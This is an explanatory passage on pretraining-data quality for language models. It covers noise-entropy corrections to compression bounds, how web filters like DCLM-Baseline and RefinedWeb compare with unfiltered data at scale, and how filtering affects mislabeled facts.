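A compression bound limits the loss on the distribution that the training data came from, including the noise. For a noisy corpus, that loss is R(h; M), but we want R(h; C). We can convert one into the other if we know the entropy of the noise.

Let H be the noise's entropy per token. No model can have an average loss below H on new noise, so R(h; N) is at least H. Putting this into the mixture identity gives

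R(h; C) ≤ (R(h; M) − αH) / (1 − α)

Suppose 10% of the sequences are uniform random tokens, so H is 10.83 nats, and a compression bound limits the mixture loss to 4.7 nats. These are the resulting limits on the clean loss:

| Method | Limit on clean loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Subtract the noise entropy | 4.0 |
| Divide by 1 − α only | 5.2 |
| Add a TV term, with B = 10.83 | 5.8 |

The TV bound allows for a model with low loss on the noise and high loss on the clean text. The noise's entropy, H, rules this out because it sets a minimum loss on the noise. The noise must account for at least 1.08 of the 4.7 nats, which leaves at most 3.62 for the clean 90%. The corrected limit is below the mixture bound whenever the mixture bound is below H, whereas the TV method always adds to the mixture bound.

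The correction is also nearly exact for a model that has learned the noise's overall statistics, because the only slack comes from the amount by which the model's loss on noise exceeds H. In the earlier example with 5% random tokens and a mixture loss of 3.39 nats, the corrected formula gives the true clean loss, 3.00 nats.

Researchers who generate the noise know its entropy, H, but the entropy of real junk is much harder to determine. Compressing the junk, or training a model on it, gives only an upper limit on H, and the formula needs a lower limit. If the assumed value is too high, the resulting bound may be false. Setting H to 0 always gives a valid bound, which is R(h; M)/(1 − α) again.

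The noise must also fill whole sequences. If it is scattered through documents, the formula bounds the loss on clean tokens that follow corrupted prefixes rather than the loss on clean documents.

### What happens when developers filter web text?

Web corpora contain many kinds of poor text, and developers usually remove most of it. Mohri and colleagues describe DCLM-Baseline, a DataComp-LM dataset that keeps only 1% to 2% of a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu, another filtered dataset, selects educational pages. When limited computing power allows training on only part of the web, the choice of filter can make a large difference.

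To see whether this remains true with more training, Mohri and colleagues applied five filters to the 670-million-token sample from their junk experiments. The filters kept these shares of the text:

| Filter | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Common English words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
| Limited repetition | 45.3% |
| English language | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
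| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They again varied model size and training length, and measured the loss on three other collections of text. With little compute, training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters still did worse on the unfiltered sample than with each of the first four filters, even after training on 100 billion tokens.

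The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for these models, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

### When is it a mistake to discard poor text?

Good text is limited, and a model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) gives the example of a training budget that covers one pass through six equal groups of web data. A developer could train on the best group six times or on the best three groups twice each, and the better choice depends on the total budget. Discarding poorer text becomes a mistake once a model would learn less from repeating the good text again than from seeing the rest for the first time.

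According to earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite, returns diminish after about four passes over the same data. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of roughly 15 trillion tokens before repetition becomes a serious problem.

Using the whole web takes far more computing. To beat RefinedWeb, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through a sample of 2 billion, and ten through a sample of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating from these results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool would beat RefinedWeb at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. Training a 17-trillion-parameter model on 10,000 trillion tokens, or about 40 passes through the pool, would take that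 much computing.

This estimate is very uncertain because the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample they tested. It also covers only one filter, and a better filter would remain useful for longer. The direction is better supported, since Liu and colleagues also found that larger models and longer training favour more varied text. Under their law, most of the corpus is still left out, but their budgets were much smaller, they had already removed duplicates, and they measured performance on benchmark questions, not web text.

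### Why does filtering help if random text does so little harm?

Filtering can help a lot even if the discarded text is harmless. Suppose the 87% of web text that RefinedWeb removes neither helped nor harmed a model. With a fixed number of training tokens, filtering would still give the model 7.7 times as much useful text. In Guo and colleagues' runs, doubling the clean text lowered the loss by 0.121 nats. At that rate, 7.7 times as much would lower it by about 0.36 nats. This gain would come from replacing useless text, just as most of the measured harm from random text comes from the clean text it displaces.

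*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) likewise concludes that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale. It warns against training only on a tiny set of excellent documents, because such a set lacks diversity.

Mohri and colleagues also found that the advantage larger models gained from added shuffled pages disappeared for the first token of a page, before any text could show whether the page was shuffled. This supports the explanation that a model can recognise junk and predict it separately.

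Longer training can't fix wrong labels, such as pages that name the wrong capital of France. Mohri and colleagues analyse this case with a simple model that gives each answer a probability equal to its share among similar training examples. If p is the share with the right answer, filtering lowers the loss by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × r)

where r is the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps divided by the share of right examples that it keeps. With 90% right answers, a filter that removes every wrong one lowers the loss by 0.105 nats. A filter that removes examples at random changes nothing, and one that keeps wrong answers twice as often as right ones raises the loss by 0.095 nats. Unlike TV, this formula depends on how common errors are among examples that resemble the question, and on whether the filter can recognise them.

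Mohri and colleagues also looked for such errors in Common Crawl by having a language model judge pages related to exam questions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. If these pages were the only relevant training examples, a perfect filter would lower the loss on the answer by about 0.07 nats. The check covered only a few subjects with rare keywords, so errors could be much more common on other topics.
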